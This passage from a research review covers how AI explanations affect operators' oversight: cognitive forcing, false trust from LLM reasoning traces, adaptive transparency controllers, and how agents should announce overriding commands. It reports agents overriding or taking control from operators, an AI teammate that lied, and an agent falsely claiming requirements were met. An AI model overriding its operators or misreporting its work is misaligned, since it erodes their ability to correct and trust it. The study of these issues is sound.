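| Kokje and colleagues, 1b: similarity score on request | The score only | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | Not measured |
| Kokje and colleagues, 2: advice only after disagreement | Advice (no explanation existed) | More correct decisions | Fewer correct decisions | Not measured |
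| Spillner and colleagues: first choice, then advice | Advice, and for half the participants an explanation | Not analysed separately | More wrong advice accepted | Higher only with explanations |

The first row is the best evidence that forcing makes people think. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those in the forcing designs and 49% for those with no AI. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The display listed what the AI had recognised, so participants could have noticed the omission, much as an operator could notice an old wind reading.

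Over all meals, the forcing designs made no difference to accuracy (57% right, compared with 56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of meals, so these averages imply that participants were right on about 72% of the other meals with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. With forcing, they followed wrong advice less often (48%, compared with 64%). These figures give a d′ of about 0.2 with immediate advice and 0.5 with forcing. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that forcing made people slightly better at judging the advice as well as warier of it.

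This result shows little about requests in particular, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled three forcing designs. One let people click a button to see the advice and its explanation, another made them choose first, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. The study found no significant differences among the designs, but only about 44 people used each one, so it could easily have missed a difference.

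The people with the button could also have done better without thinking harder, because they saw the wrong advice only if they clicked. Suppose that, on meals where the advice was wrong, they were right 8% of the time when they clicked, like people who saw the advice immediately, and 49% of the time when they didn't, like people with no AI. They would then reach the pooled figure of 27% by leaving the advice closed on 46% of those meals.

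If anything, trust was lower with forcing, the opposite of the Melbourne result. Participants rated their trust in the AI 3.72 out of 5 with forcing and 3.91 without, but the difference was not significant. It was significant among people who enjoy effortful thinking (3.56 with forcing, 3.89 without), who also gained most from forcing when the AI was wrong. Participants who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong advice about which ingredient to remove.

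### Asking for advice and asking for reasons

The first two face-matching experiments, with 80 and 77 participants, show that the effect of asking depends on what people have to ask for. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. In Experiment 1a, participants could press a key to see its verdict of "match" or "mismatch", and they did so for 27% of pairs. They agreed with the verdict more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, mainly because they accepted more correct verdicts. They were no better at rejecting wrong ones.

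That looks more like the second hypothesis than the first. However, Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for explanations when they were unsure. If so, they had little judgement of their own to compare with the verdict, and asking may not have made them less critical than they would otherwise have been.

Experiment 1b is closer to demand-driven transparency, because the AI's verdict was always visible. Participants could ask for the AI's similarity score for the two faces, where anything above 60% counted as a match. After asking, they agreed with the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically. This made their decisions worse when the verdict was correct and seemed to improve them when it was wrong, though the improvement was not significant.

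People who request a verdict may be undecided and ready to accept it, whereas people who request more information about a verdict already doubt it. Their doubts were only a weak sign that the AI was wrong. They asked for the score on 19.9% of pairs where the AI was wrong and 12.0% of pairs where it was right. Because the AI was seldom wrong, it was still right about 88% of the time when they asked, compared with about 93% when they didn't.

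A similarity score also gives no reasons, so it is unlikely to have resolved those doubts. Kokje and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Papenkordt, asking for written explanations increased reliance. People rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice as often as before. The two results may differ because the explanations had different content, although the tasks also differed.

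### Deciding before seeing the advice

Operators might think harder if they had to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In Kokje and colleagues' Experiment 2, 86 participants judged each pair alone, saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs, and then made a final decision. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first judgement, participants kept their judgement 84% of the time.

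But in 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, participants had made the same mistake themselves, so nothing prompted them to look again. The published percentages imply these rates for the final decisions:

| | Verdict shown with each pair | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Disagreed when the AI was wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| d′ | about 2.1 | about 2.0 |
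| c | about −0.49 | about −0.70 |

Participants were about equally good at distinguishing right from wrong verdicts, but their final decisions leaned further towards the AI's. The gains when the AI was right and the losses when it was wrong nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

Spillner and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage to choosing before seeing the AI's prediction. Half their participants chose first, saw the prediction and then made a final choice, while the others saw the prediction immediately. Those who chose first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong prediction. For example, if 40% of people who saw a wrong prediction immediately accepted it, about 51% of those who chose first would accept it.

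The procedure also changed how explanations affected trust. With explanations, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 for people who chose first and 3.09 for the others. Without explanations, it was 3.20 and 3.25. People who chose first and then saw an explanation trusted the AI most, although choosing first made people more likely to accept its mistakes. This is roughly what the second hypothesis predicts, but the increase in over-reliance didn't depend on whether people saw an explanation. Trust and agreement with the AI were only weakly correlated (r = 0.25), so differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

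Two things may explain why deciding first backfired here when forcing seemed to help with the meals. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest, so a participant who looked carefully had solid grounds for rejecting bad advice, but nobody can be sure from a table of grades whether a student will drop out. The explanations also listed the three facts that best supported the prediction, even when it was wrong, and someone who had already struggled with the decision could easily find such a list convincing.

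### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Letting people request explanations can improve their decisions only if the explanations are useful. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations didn't reduce the errors people made by relying too much on an automated system, and sometimes increased them, but people finished sooner and often made more accurate decisions overall. As in the vehicle experiments, explanations can evidently help people use good advice without helping them catch bad advice.

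One possible reason is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, as the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues. Spillner and colleagues (2025) measured how often people abandoned their first choice when the AI disagreed with it. Among people with no experience of AI who saw written explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Those with experience switched less often, at 51.1% and 36.9%, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

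More accurate explanations don't always make trust more accurate. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of textual and visual explanations for medical images, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with an AI whose conclusion was wrong. True statements about fuel and distance could similarly mislead an operator into accepting a bad plan.

### Easy decisions and hard ones

Whether an explanation helps may depend on how hard the decision is. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to identify professions from short biographies. An AI suggested one of five professions, and about half the participants were also automatically shown highlights on the words that counted most for and against its suggestion.

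The researchers analysed 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly. They defined difficulty by how much people disagreed about a biography when they had no AI to help:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest that share can be with five options. Difficulty was 0.125 if 90% chose the same profession and 0.625 if only half did.

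Participants with highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions for easy biographies, but this benefit shrank as difficulty increased and, in the fitted model, disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues think people can check the AI's reasoning only when they already have a good idea of the answer.

The evidence for this pattern is modest. The effect of highlights on agreement with the AI's mistakes changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.12). Even for easy biographies, people with highlights accepted more wrong answers than people with no AI. The analysis left out correct suggestions, so it can't show whether highlights helped people tell correct suggestions from wrong ones or made them warier of all suggestions.

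### False trust from language models

Explanations from language models are usually fluent, which can make them hard to judge. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that most would struggle to solve. Each person saw eight answers from a model, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Each of the five groups of 25 saw different explanations.

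One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and another saw a summary of the trace. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The d′ values follow from the acceptance rates.

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
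| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this, because false trust was highest with no explanation, and people who saw the full trace had about the same d′ as those who saw both sides.

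The group shown arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the group given no explanation would run from about 21 percentage points lower to 7 points higher, so the idea is worth testing in a larger study.

More worryingly, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues, whose 301 participants became more confident in a model's answers when its explanations were longer, but no better at recognising the wrong ones. An operator who gets a satisfying reply to a question may likewise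 trust the agent more without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

### What if people ask mostly about hard cases?

In the vehicle experiments, students asked for more explanation on missions they had rated as difficult. If explanations help least with difficult decisions, people are asking for more explanation where they have least to gain from it.

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, half in cases that look easy and half in cases that look hard. Reading the explanation raises the operator's chance of catching a mistake by 20 percentage points in the easy-looking cases and not at all in the hard-looking ones. An operator who reads every explanation catches 10 extra mistakes. One who opens 20% of the explanations in easy-looking cases and 80% in hard-looking ones reads half of the explanations but catches only two extra mistakes. If explanations helped only in the hard-looking cases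 instead, this operator would catch eight extra mistakes.

If Zhang and colleagues' pattern is general, letting people request explanations won't by itself calibrate their trust, but some results contradict that pattern. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, showing the AI's route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes. Palod and colleagues found that explanations helped people most when they were less sure how to solve the problem. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 47% of judgements were correct without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. Among those who said they knew the answer, 80% were correct without an explanation and between 62% and 79% with one, although that group probably made few judgements.

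Radiologists are another exception. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the AI cut the automation bias rate among the least experienced readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

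These results make more sense if we separate the difficulty of solving a task from the difficulty of checking the AI's answer. A large maze takes effort to solve, but anyone can see whether a suggested route passes through a wall. Similarly, a heatmap can show that the AI relied on the wrong part of an image. But when a biography could describe either a physician or a surgeon, highlighting a few words doesn't settle which is right, even though the text is easy to read.

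The operator guarding the platform could face both kinds of case. The drone's arrival time takes effort to work out but is easy to check, so opening the explanation should help. Deciding whether the approaching vessel is hostile may be hard because the evidence is ambiguous, and listing the agent's reasons may only make its opinion more persuasive. If operators ask mainly about cases like the vessel, their trust could rise without becoming more accurate.

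A designer could also leave part of the checking to the operator. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. They were given suggested solutions with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance. People could check the suggestions themselves in both tasks, so the result may not apply to ambiguous cases.

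## Can the system decide when and how much to explain?

A system can decide when and how much to explain, but experiments haven't yet shown that this works better than a good fixed display. In the most thorough test, an adaptive system produced a compromise between accuracy and speed that a designer could also get by fixing the amount of explanation. Simpler designs put the facts in a better order, or show a summary and keep the details available. These can save effort or time, but there is little evidence that they help people catch an agent's mistakes.

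### A controller that estimates trust and workload

Akash and colleagues built their adaptive system for a simulated search of buildings that might contain gunmen. Before each building, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and participants chose which to wear. A search took 3 seconds in light armour, plus 20 seconds to recover if gunmen were inside, and always took 7 seconds in heavy armour. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time.

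With low transparency, the robot reported only whether it had detected gunmen and which armour to wear. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building. The controller chose among these levels by repeating four steps:

1. Estimate how likely it is that the participant's trust is high rather than low, and likewise for workload.
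2. Choose the transparency level with the highest expected reward.
3. Record whether the participant agrees with the robot and how long they take.
4. Update the estimates and move on to the next building.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the current probability that the participant is in state s, such as high trust and low workload. T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ given a, which covers the robot's recommendation, whether its previous recommendation was right, and the transparency level. The term p(o | s′) is the probability of the observed behaviour in the new state. The researchers estimated these probabilities from data on 196 people who used all three transparency levels in separate missions.

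In the fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust disagree 99.7% of the time. A new participant has an 87% chance of being in the high-trust state. If we ignore changes of state between buildings, one disagreement cuts that estimate to about 13%, and one agreement raises it to almost 100%. The controller's trust estimate therefore reflects little more than the participant's last decision. Someone who rejects bad advice after seeing gunmen in the thermal images gets the same low estimate as someone who distrusts the robot.

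The reward combines the two goals:

R = ζ R_T + (1 − ζ) R_W

R_T is the expected search time and R_W is the expected response time, and both count as penalties. Response time averages about 0.7 seconds in the low-workload state and 3.0 seconds in the high-workload state. The weight ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much good decisions matter compared with fast ones. Later buildings count slightly less than the current one.

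The robot's accuracy determines the expected search times. For example, agreeing to light armour takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average.

| Robot's recommendation | Participant agrees | Participant disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

So the controller gets a higher reward when participants distrust recommendations of light armour and trust recommendations of heavy armour. With ζ = 0.50, it never chose high transparency, because the images slowed participants down too much. With ζ = 0.91 or 0.95, it showed the images when it estimated that trust was very high, to give participants a chance to notice a mistake.

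The researchers then tested the controller on new participants and kept the data from 100 people in one study and 97 in another. Each person completed three missions, some with the controller and some with a fixed level of transparency. Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. All three versions of the controller fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The version with ζ = 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency.

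As with the adaptable displays, any mixture of levels could produce results in between. To show that its estimates of trust and workload are useful, the controller would have to do better than the same mixture of levels assigned to buildings at random.

### Choosing the order of the facts

Progressive explanation changes the order of an explanation so that each new fact requires little rethinking. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, start from the differences between what a robot believes and what a person believes. Each step of the explanation corrects one belief, after which the person may need a new plan. The best order makes the sum

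ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ

as small as possible, where ρᵢ measures how much the i-th fact changes the person's best plan. It could be the change in the plan's cost, or the number of edits needed to turn the old plan into the new one.

In their example, Amy wants to go shopping at an outlet. Her friend tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. Using the paper's figures, the cost of Amy's best plan falls from 5 to 1 and then rises to 9 because she has to go to the park instead, a total change of 12. If she hears about the holiday first, the cost goes from 5 to 10 and then to 9, a total change of 6.

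The same thing could happen on the offshore platform. Suppose the operator expects to send the drone. They hear that the wind will slow it and switch to the boat, then learn that the boat has engine trouble and switch back. If they hear about the boat first, they never have to change their plan.

*Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea with people finding a route out of a damaged nuclear plant. Participants learned about the dangerous locations one at a time. The study compared a progressive order with a random order and an order based on distance from the start. The progressive order came from a model trained on the orders that other people had used to explain the same kind of situation.

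| Order | People | Correct plans | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 27 | 26 (96%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 48 | 41 (85%) | 52.5 |
| By distance | 12 | 8 (67%) | 58.4 |

Workload, measured by weighted NASA-TLX ratings without the performance item, was significantly lower with the progressive order. Its advantage over a random order in correct plans could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.25 by Fisher's exact test). The researchers excluded 76 of their 163 recruits for failing a check question or taking more than four minutes. This is a problem for a study of workload because the people who ran out of time may have been the most overloaded.

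Still, this is some evidence that a compulsory sequence is less tiring when the designer orders it well. The experiment didn't include people who chose their own order, so we don't know whether a good sequence would match demand-driven transparency.

The method also assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. If the agent relied on an hour-old wind reading and the operator knew the current wind, the software would treat the operator's belief as the mistake and look for the order of explanation that made the outdated reading easiest to accept. Zhang and Zakershahrak compare their approach to nudging and persuasion.

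### Pruning the explanation

Other software decides which facts to leave out. In *But Why?*, another paper from the OZCHI workshop, Wark and colleagues describe AIM, a system that lets one operator supervise more than a dozen vehicles. AIM records which reports, calculations and events led to which tasks. When a new intelligence report means that a drone may need a new task, AIM traces the causes back through this record and arranges them in a tree. Each branch supports the one above it, for example by giving background or elaborating on a point.

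The software then prunes the tree using a model of what the operator needs, what they have already seen, and how busy they are. The operator gets a notification that an explanation is available, and a virtual presenter then narrates what remains of the tree while the map highlights the places involved. As operators become familiar with the situation, the story should ideally shrink to an ordinary display.

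This could avoid repeating what the operator already knows, but Wark and colleagues report no test with operators. Pruning could also remove an important fact. For example, the software might treat the age of a wind reading as background and cut it when the operator is busy and unlikely to look for it.

### A summary with the details underneath

Layered disclosure keeps a short statement on screen and lets the operator open the details. Tatasciore and colleagues tested a version of this, an adaptable display, in their second experiment. It didn't make participants better at telling good advice from bad.

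*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a language-model agent that carries out tasks on the web, each with 12 participants from a large technology firm. In the first study, participants worked with the agent's full trace, a list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed.

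The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took longer to use. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows a sensible process even when the agent did one of the steps badly.

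In the third study, participants judged four answers with the full trace and four with the same trace plus a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant steps. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows are inferred from the published averages.

| | Full trace | Full trace with linked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
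| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The summary helped people find errors faster but not more often, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. A requirement got a green tick if the agent claimed to have met it, even when that claim was false. The characteristic weakness of a summary is that it can repeat the agent's mistake in a form that looks checked.

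The assumptions seem more promising. Participants liked them, and in the second study some had used them to find errors. For the platform operator, "assumes the wind is still 15 knots; reading is 60 minutes old" would be a more useful first layer than "wind checked". The study didn't test whether hiding the details would do harm, because both conditions showed the full trace on screen.

Making the details easier to request doesn't solve the problem either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications with advice from an AI. Some could open explanations on a dashboard, and others could get them through a conversation. The conversation group trusted the AI more, but both groups relied on it too much, and using a language model to run the conversation made the overreliance worse.

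### Reports from agents while they work

Language-model agents often work for minutes at a time, so designers also have to decide what the agent should report before it finishes. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr et al., 2026) tested an in-car voice assistant with 45 people who were also doing another task. The assistant either announced its planned steps and intermediate results or stayed silent until its final answer. People found the assistant faster, trusted it more, and had a lower task load when it gave these reports.

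A side panel called Sidecar, by contrast, increased users' reported mental workload. It shows short notes about decisions the agent has made without being asked, along with ideas for what to do next, and users can open any note for details. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the ordinary interface in a study of 16 people making videos or web applications. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with the panel, compared with 35% without it. They also felt more involved in the agent's work.

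The two results may differ because one kind of report takes more work from the user. Users don't need to respond when an assistant announces that it is checking the calendar, but when an agent reports that it has chosen a formula, they have reason to check whether the formula is right. Some of that extra work is useful, and participants welcomed thinking more about their task. They were less happy about having to interpret suggestions that were several steps ahead of the agent. Neither higher trust nor closer attention shows that people caught more errors.

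An agent can also stop and ask for confirmation. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming intermediate steps took less total time than checking everything at the end, and 77% of participants disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work. This saved the most time when the agent made a mistake early. If an agent takes ten 30-second steps and goes wrong at the second, checking after the third step instead of at the end reduces the work done after the mistake from 240 seconds to 30.

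That study proposes estimating how likely the agent is to get each step right. The estimates would be cautious at first, so checks would be frequent. This seems better than relying on how hard the task looks to the user. Participants expected easy tasks to need fewer checks, but the agent often failed at filling a shopping cart, which many of them considered trivial.

Kirmayr and colleagues likewise suggest starting with detailed reports and saying less as the assistant proves reliable. But the detail may then disappear just as people stop checking. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people planned work for a group of agents. Their trust averaged 5.5 out of 7 during the task, compared with 3.6 for language models in general beforehand, and they checked fewer intermediate results in the second half of the session. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people supervising an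 agent's plans, found that plausible plans could easily lead users to misplace their trust.

Akash and colleagues' controller does almost the reverse when ζ is high, showing the most detail to the people who seem to trust the robot most. That makes sense for a robot that is wrong 30% of the time. Cutting the detail makes more sense for an agent that has earned its operator's trust, so the right schedule depends on both the agent's reliability and the operator's trust in it.

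### What if the system misjudges the operator?

An operator's behaviour is often ambiguous. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) gives the example of a car that asks its driver to look up from a film because of roadworks ahead. The driver glances at the road and says, "I'm ready." This response could mean that the driver understands the situation, trusts the car, or just wants to cooperate. The car's request also helped produce the response, so the response is weak evidence of what the driver would have noticed alone.

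The armour controller has a similar problem. Thermal images take time to read, and the controller treats slow responses as a sign of high workload, so it could remove the images while an operator is studying them carefully and coping well. One remedy would be to let operators keep a display open, which would add some of the control of demand-driven transparency to the adaptive system.

Changing the display can also distract users. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted their model to missions with a fixed level of transparency, but the controller sometimes changed levels rapidly from one building to the next. The model therefore leaves out any effect of the changes themselves. Pu and colleagues dropped an early design in which whole cards appeared and disappeared because it drew users' attention. In the final version, the cards stay in place and only their text changes.

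An adaptive display also makes a missing warning harder to interpret. An operator who sees no warning about the wind reading on a fixed display can assume there isn't one, but an adaptive display may have left it out because the system classified the operator as too busy.

### Could a controller raise trust that isn't deserved?

A system rewarded for trust or agreement would learn to show whatever made people say yes, and an explanation that revealed a mistake would lower its reward. Akash and colleagues avoid this by rewarding shorter searches and faster responses. With the 70% robot, their controller receives more reward when people become warier of light armour.

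But this protection depends on knowing how reliable the robot is. If r is the robot's accuracy, agreeing to light armour takes 3 + 20(1 − r) seconds on average, which is less than the 7 seconds for heavy armour only if r is above 0.8. Suppose the designers believe the robot is right 90% of the time, but it is actually right 70% of the time. The controller would calculate that agreeing takes 5 seconds on average and would favour displays that encourage people to agree. Each agreement would actually take 9 seconds on average, 2 more than wearing heavy armour.

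## How should an agent explain that it has overridden its operator?

An agent that overrides its operator should probably say, without being asked, that it has overridden a command, what it is doing instead, what triggered the change, and how the operator can reverse the override. The operator can then ask for the evidence. This recommendation is an inference, because none of the studies in this section compared explanations on request with explanations in a fixed order after an override. They tested household robots, pilots, drivers and people reading written scenarios.

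### Blocking a command, replacing it and taking control

Suppose the operator guarding the offshore platform orders a drone to fly straight to the unidentified vessel, a flight that should take nine minutes. The route crosses a corridor that helicopters use to reach the platform, and the drone has received a notice closing the corridor until 14:30. Its software could override the order in three ways.

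| Override | What the drone does | What the operator may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Hovers at the edge of the corridor | The drone is on its way |
| Replacing | Flies around the corridor and arrives in 13 minutes | The drone is on the direct route |
| Taking control | Ignores the operator's joystick and steers away | The joystick or the radio link has failed |

Blocking leaves the vessel unvisited, but the operator can still choose what happens next. Replacing the command achieves most of what the operator wanted, but commits the drone to a plan the operator didn't choose. Taking control also removes the operator's usual means of correcting a mistake.

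All three differ from advice, which has no effect until the operator accepts it, so there is time to read the explanation first. An override may be over before the operator can ask about it, as when a car brakes by itself for a second. The operator also knows when advice has arrived but may not notice an override. A drone on a detour looks much like one on its planned route, especially to someone also watching a second drone and a boat. Since operators ask mainly when they notice something odd, an agent that explained its overrides only on request would leave the unnoticed ones unexplained.

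Everyone agrees that the operator may reject advice, but an override also puts the agent's authority in dispute, and the operator may reasonably want to know what entitled it to act. The agent could explain a detour by saying "The corridor is closed," but if it says "Helicopter control closed the corridor, and its closures outrank your orders," the operator also learns who was entitled to decide and whom to call if the closure is a mistake.

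### Do reasons make disobedience acceptable?

Rui Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain*, ran an online experiment with 156 people on how a teammate's explanations affect trust. Explanations raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed a person's orders, but lowered it when the AI had lied. This may be because explaining disobedience can show that the act served the team, while explaining a lie mostly confirms the deception. However, higher trust is desirable only if the disobedience was justified, and a persuasive excuse for a bad decision could also raise trust.

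The content of the explanation also matters. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied what they call repairs, in which a robot that can't carry out a request as given does something else. In one story, a user asks a robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter. Another member of the household has told the robot to keep the counter clear because of painting, so it puts them on the table.

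In their online study, 162 people each read four versions of one of six such stories, in random order. The percentages below come from participants' written answers.

| What the robot did and explained | Found the robot's response appropriate | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing and explained nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Repaired, and named the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
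| Repaired, and gave the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Repaired, and gave the reasons for the conflict and the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

The robot did the same thing in the last three versions, so the explanation accounts for the rise from 47.5% to 76.5%. Naming a type of conflict, such as a clash with existing rules, left people asking which rules. The largest improvement came from giving the specific reason for the conflict, and giving the reason for choosing that repair added less. Trust ratings were also higher in the two versions that gave specific reasons than in the one that named only the type of conflict.

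The first row is less informative because it differs from the others in both the action and the explanation. The online study had no version in which the robot repaired without explaining, so we can't tell how people would have judged that. Everyone also read all four versions, so those who saw the fullest explanation first already knew the reason when they judged the less complete ones. That probably made the differences look smaller than they would in practice.

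Some repairs in the study filled a gap in the user's order rather than overriding it, as when a user asks for "a drink" and the robot picks one. The groceries story is the closest to the drone's detour, since one person's instruction blocks another's. In that story, only 11% of participants called the robot's repair inappropriate, the lowest figure for any story.

Good reasons didn't make up for a bad substitute. In another story, the user asks the robot to walk the dogs, which it physically can't do, so it opens the back door to let them out. 65% of the people who read this story called the repair inappropriate, mostly because an open door endangers the dogs and the house. An explanation can also give people a new reason to object. A robot told to clean the kitchen table, which someone else had reserved, cleaned the counter instead because the user usually cleaned it before dinner. Some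 participants found it creepy that the robot had learned their routine. An operator who objects more strongly after hearing the true reason may have understood the agent perfectly well.

### When automation takes a task without consent

When a system takes over tasks, its operator can lose track of which ones it has taken. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 US Army aviators who did four computer tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a target and managing fuel. Whenever a model estimated that a pilot's workload was too high, the software either proposed automating one task or automated it. When the estimate fell too low, the task could go back to the pilot.

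With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the software made the transfer, and the pilot could not refuse or undo it. In the "transparent" blocks, pilots also had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for transferring tasks, and let them adjust some of the software's settings. Each pilot completed a ten-minute block in each of the four combinations.

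| Average | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, with panel | Forced, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Radio task score (0–100) | 61.7 | 47.7 | 76.7 | 40.8 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated (%) | 12.4 | 18.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 61.8 | 61.1 | 59.9 | 62.2 |

The researchers measured pilots' comprehension by pausing the simulation and asking them questions such as which tasks had been automated in the last round. Pilots scored about 0.84 after voluntary handoffs and 0.64 after forced ones (p < 0.001). Part of the gap is probably because people remember a handoff they chose themselves. An operator whose drone has changed course without notice also lacks that memory.

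After forced handoffs, comprehension was lower with the panel than without it. The panel explained how the software made transfers in general, but a pilot busy with four tasks still had to notice that one had just happened. This suggests that an override needs its own announcement, even when a permanent display already shows the agent's reasoning.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improve trust, but the pilots' trust ratings didn't differ reliably between voluntary and forced handoffs. They base the conclusion on gaze. After forced handoffs, the pilots spent more time watching the fuel task while the automation was doing it (p = 0.049), which the researchers interpret as distrust. But watching was also sensible, because the automation was designed to score about 80% and the pilots could not take the task back from it.

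Their conclusions about the panel are harder to use because their published averages don't support them. They write that the panel raised workload, made multitasking less efficient and weakened pilots' ability to predict what would happen next. But rated workload barely changed in any condition, and the other two measures were higher with the panel. Multitasking efficiency was 0.76 and 0.83 with it, against 0.62 and 0.64 without it, and scores for predicting events were 0.72 and 0.54, against 0.21 and 0.36. Either the labels or the interpretation must be wrong.

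The report recommends explanations on demand. It also says that forced takeovers, which it would reserve for emergencies, should come with a clear justification and a quick way to regain control. These ideas are reasonable, but the experiment tested none of them. The panel was either always visible or absent, the software gave no justification at the moment of transfer, and pilots could not undo a forced takeover.

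In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), 72 participants worked with agents in a firefighting simulation. The agents assigned each morally sensitive decision, such as whether to send firefighters into a burning building to rescue a critically injured victim, either to themselves or to the participant. Participants could take decisions back from the agents. Some participants got no explanation of the assignments, some saw which features of the situation had influenced the assignments, and some saw the potential consequences of the decision.

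Participants disagreed with the agents more and took back more decisions when they saw the consequences. The effect was greater for more sensitive decisions. They also had more moral trust in an agent that left more decisions to them. Explaining consequences can therefore encourage operators to challenge an override, which helps if they are likely to decide better than the agent and does harm otherwise.

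### Telling a driver why the car is braking

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) tested brief explanations in a driving simulator, using a car that braked automatically and announced the braking just beforehand. A message about the action alone, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Drivers preferred the reason alone, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with it. Giving both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

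Messages that gave only the action had a bad result, which may surprise designers who assume that an alert is harmless. A driver who hears only that the car is braking still has to find out why, with very little time to do it. The first message about an override should therefore include the trigger. The combined message is unpleasant, so it should be short, but it should still give both the action and the trigger if the operator has to respond safely.

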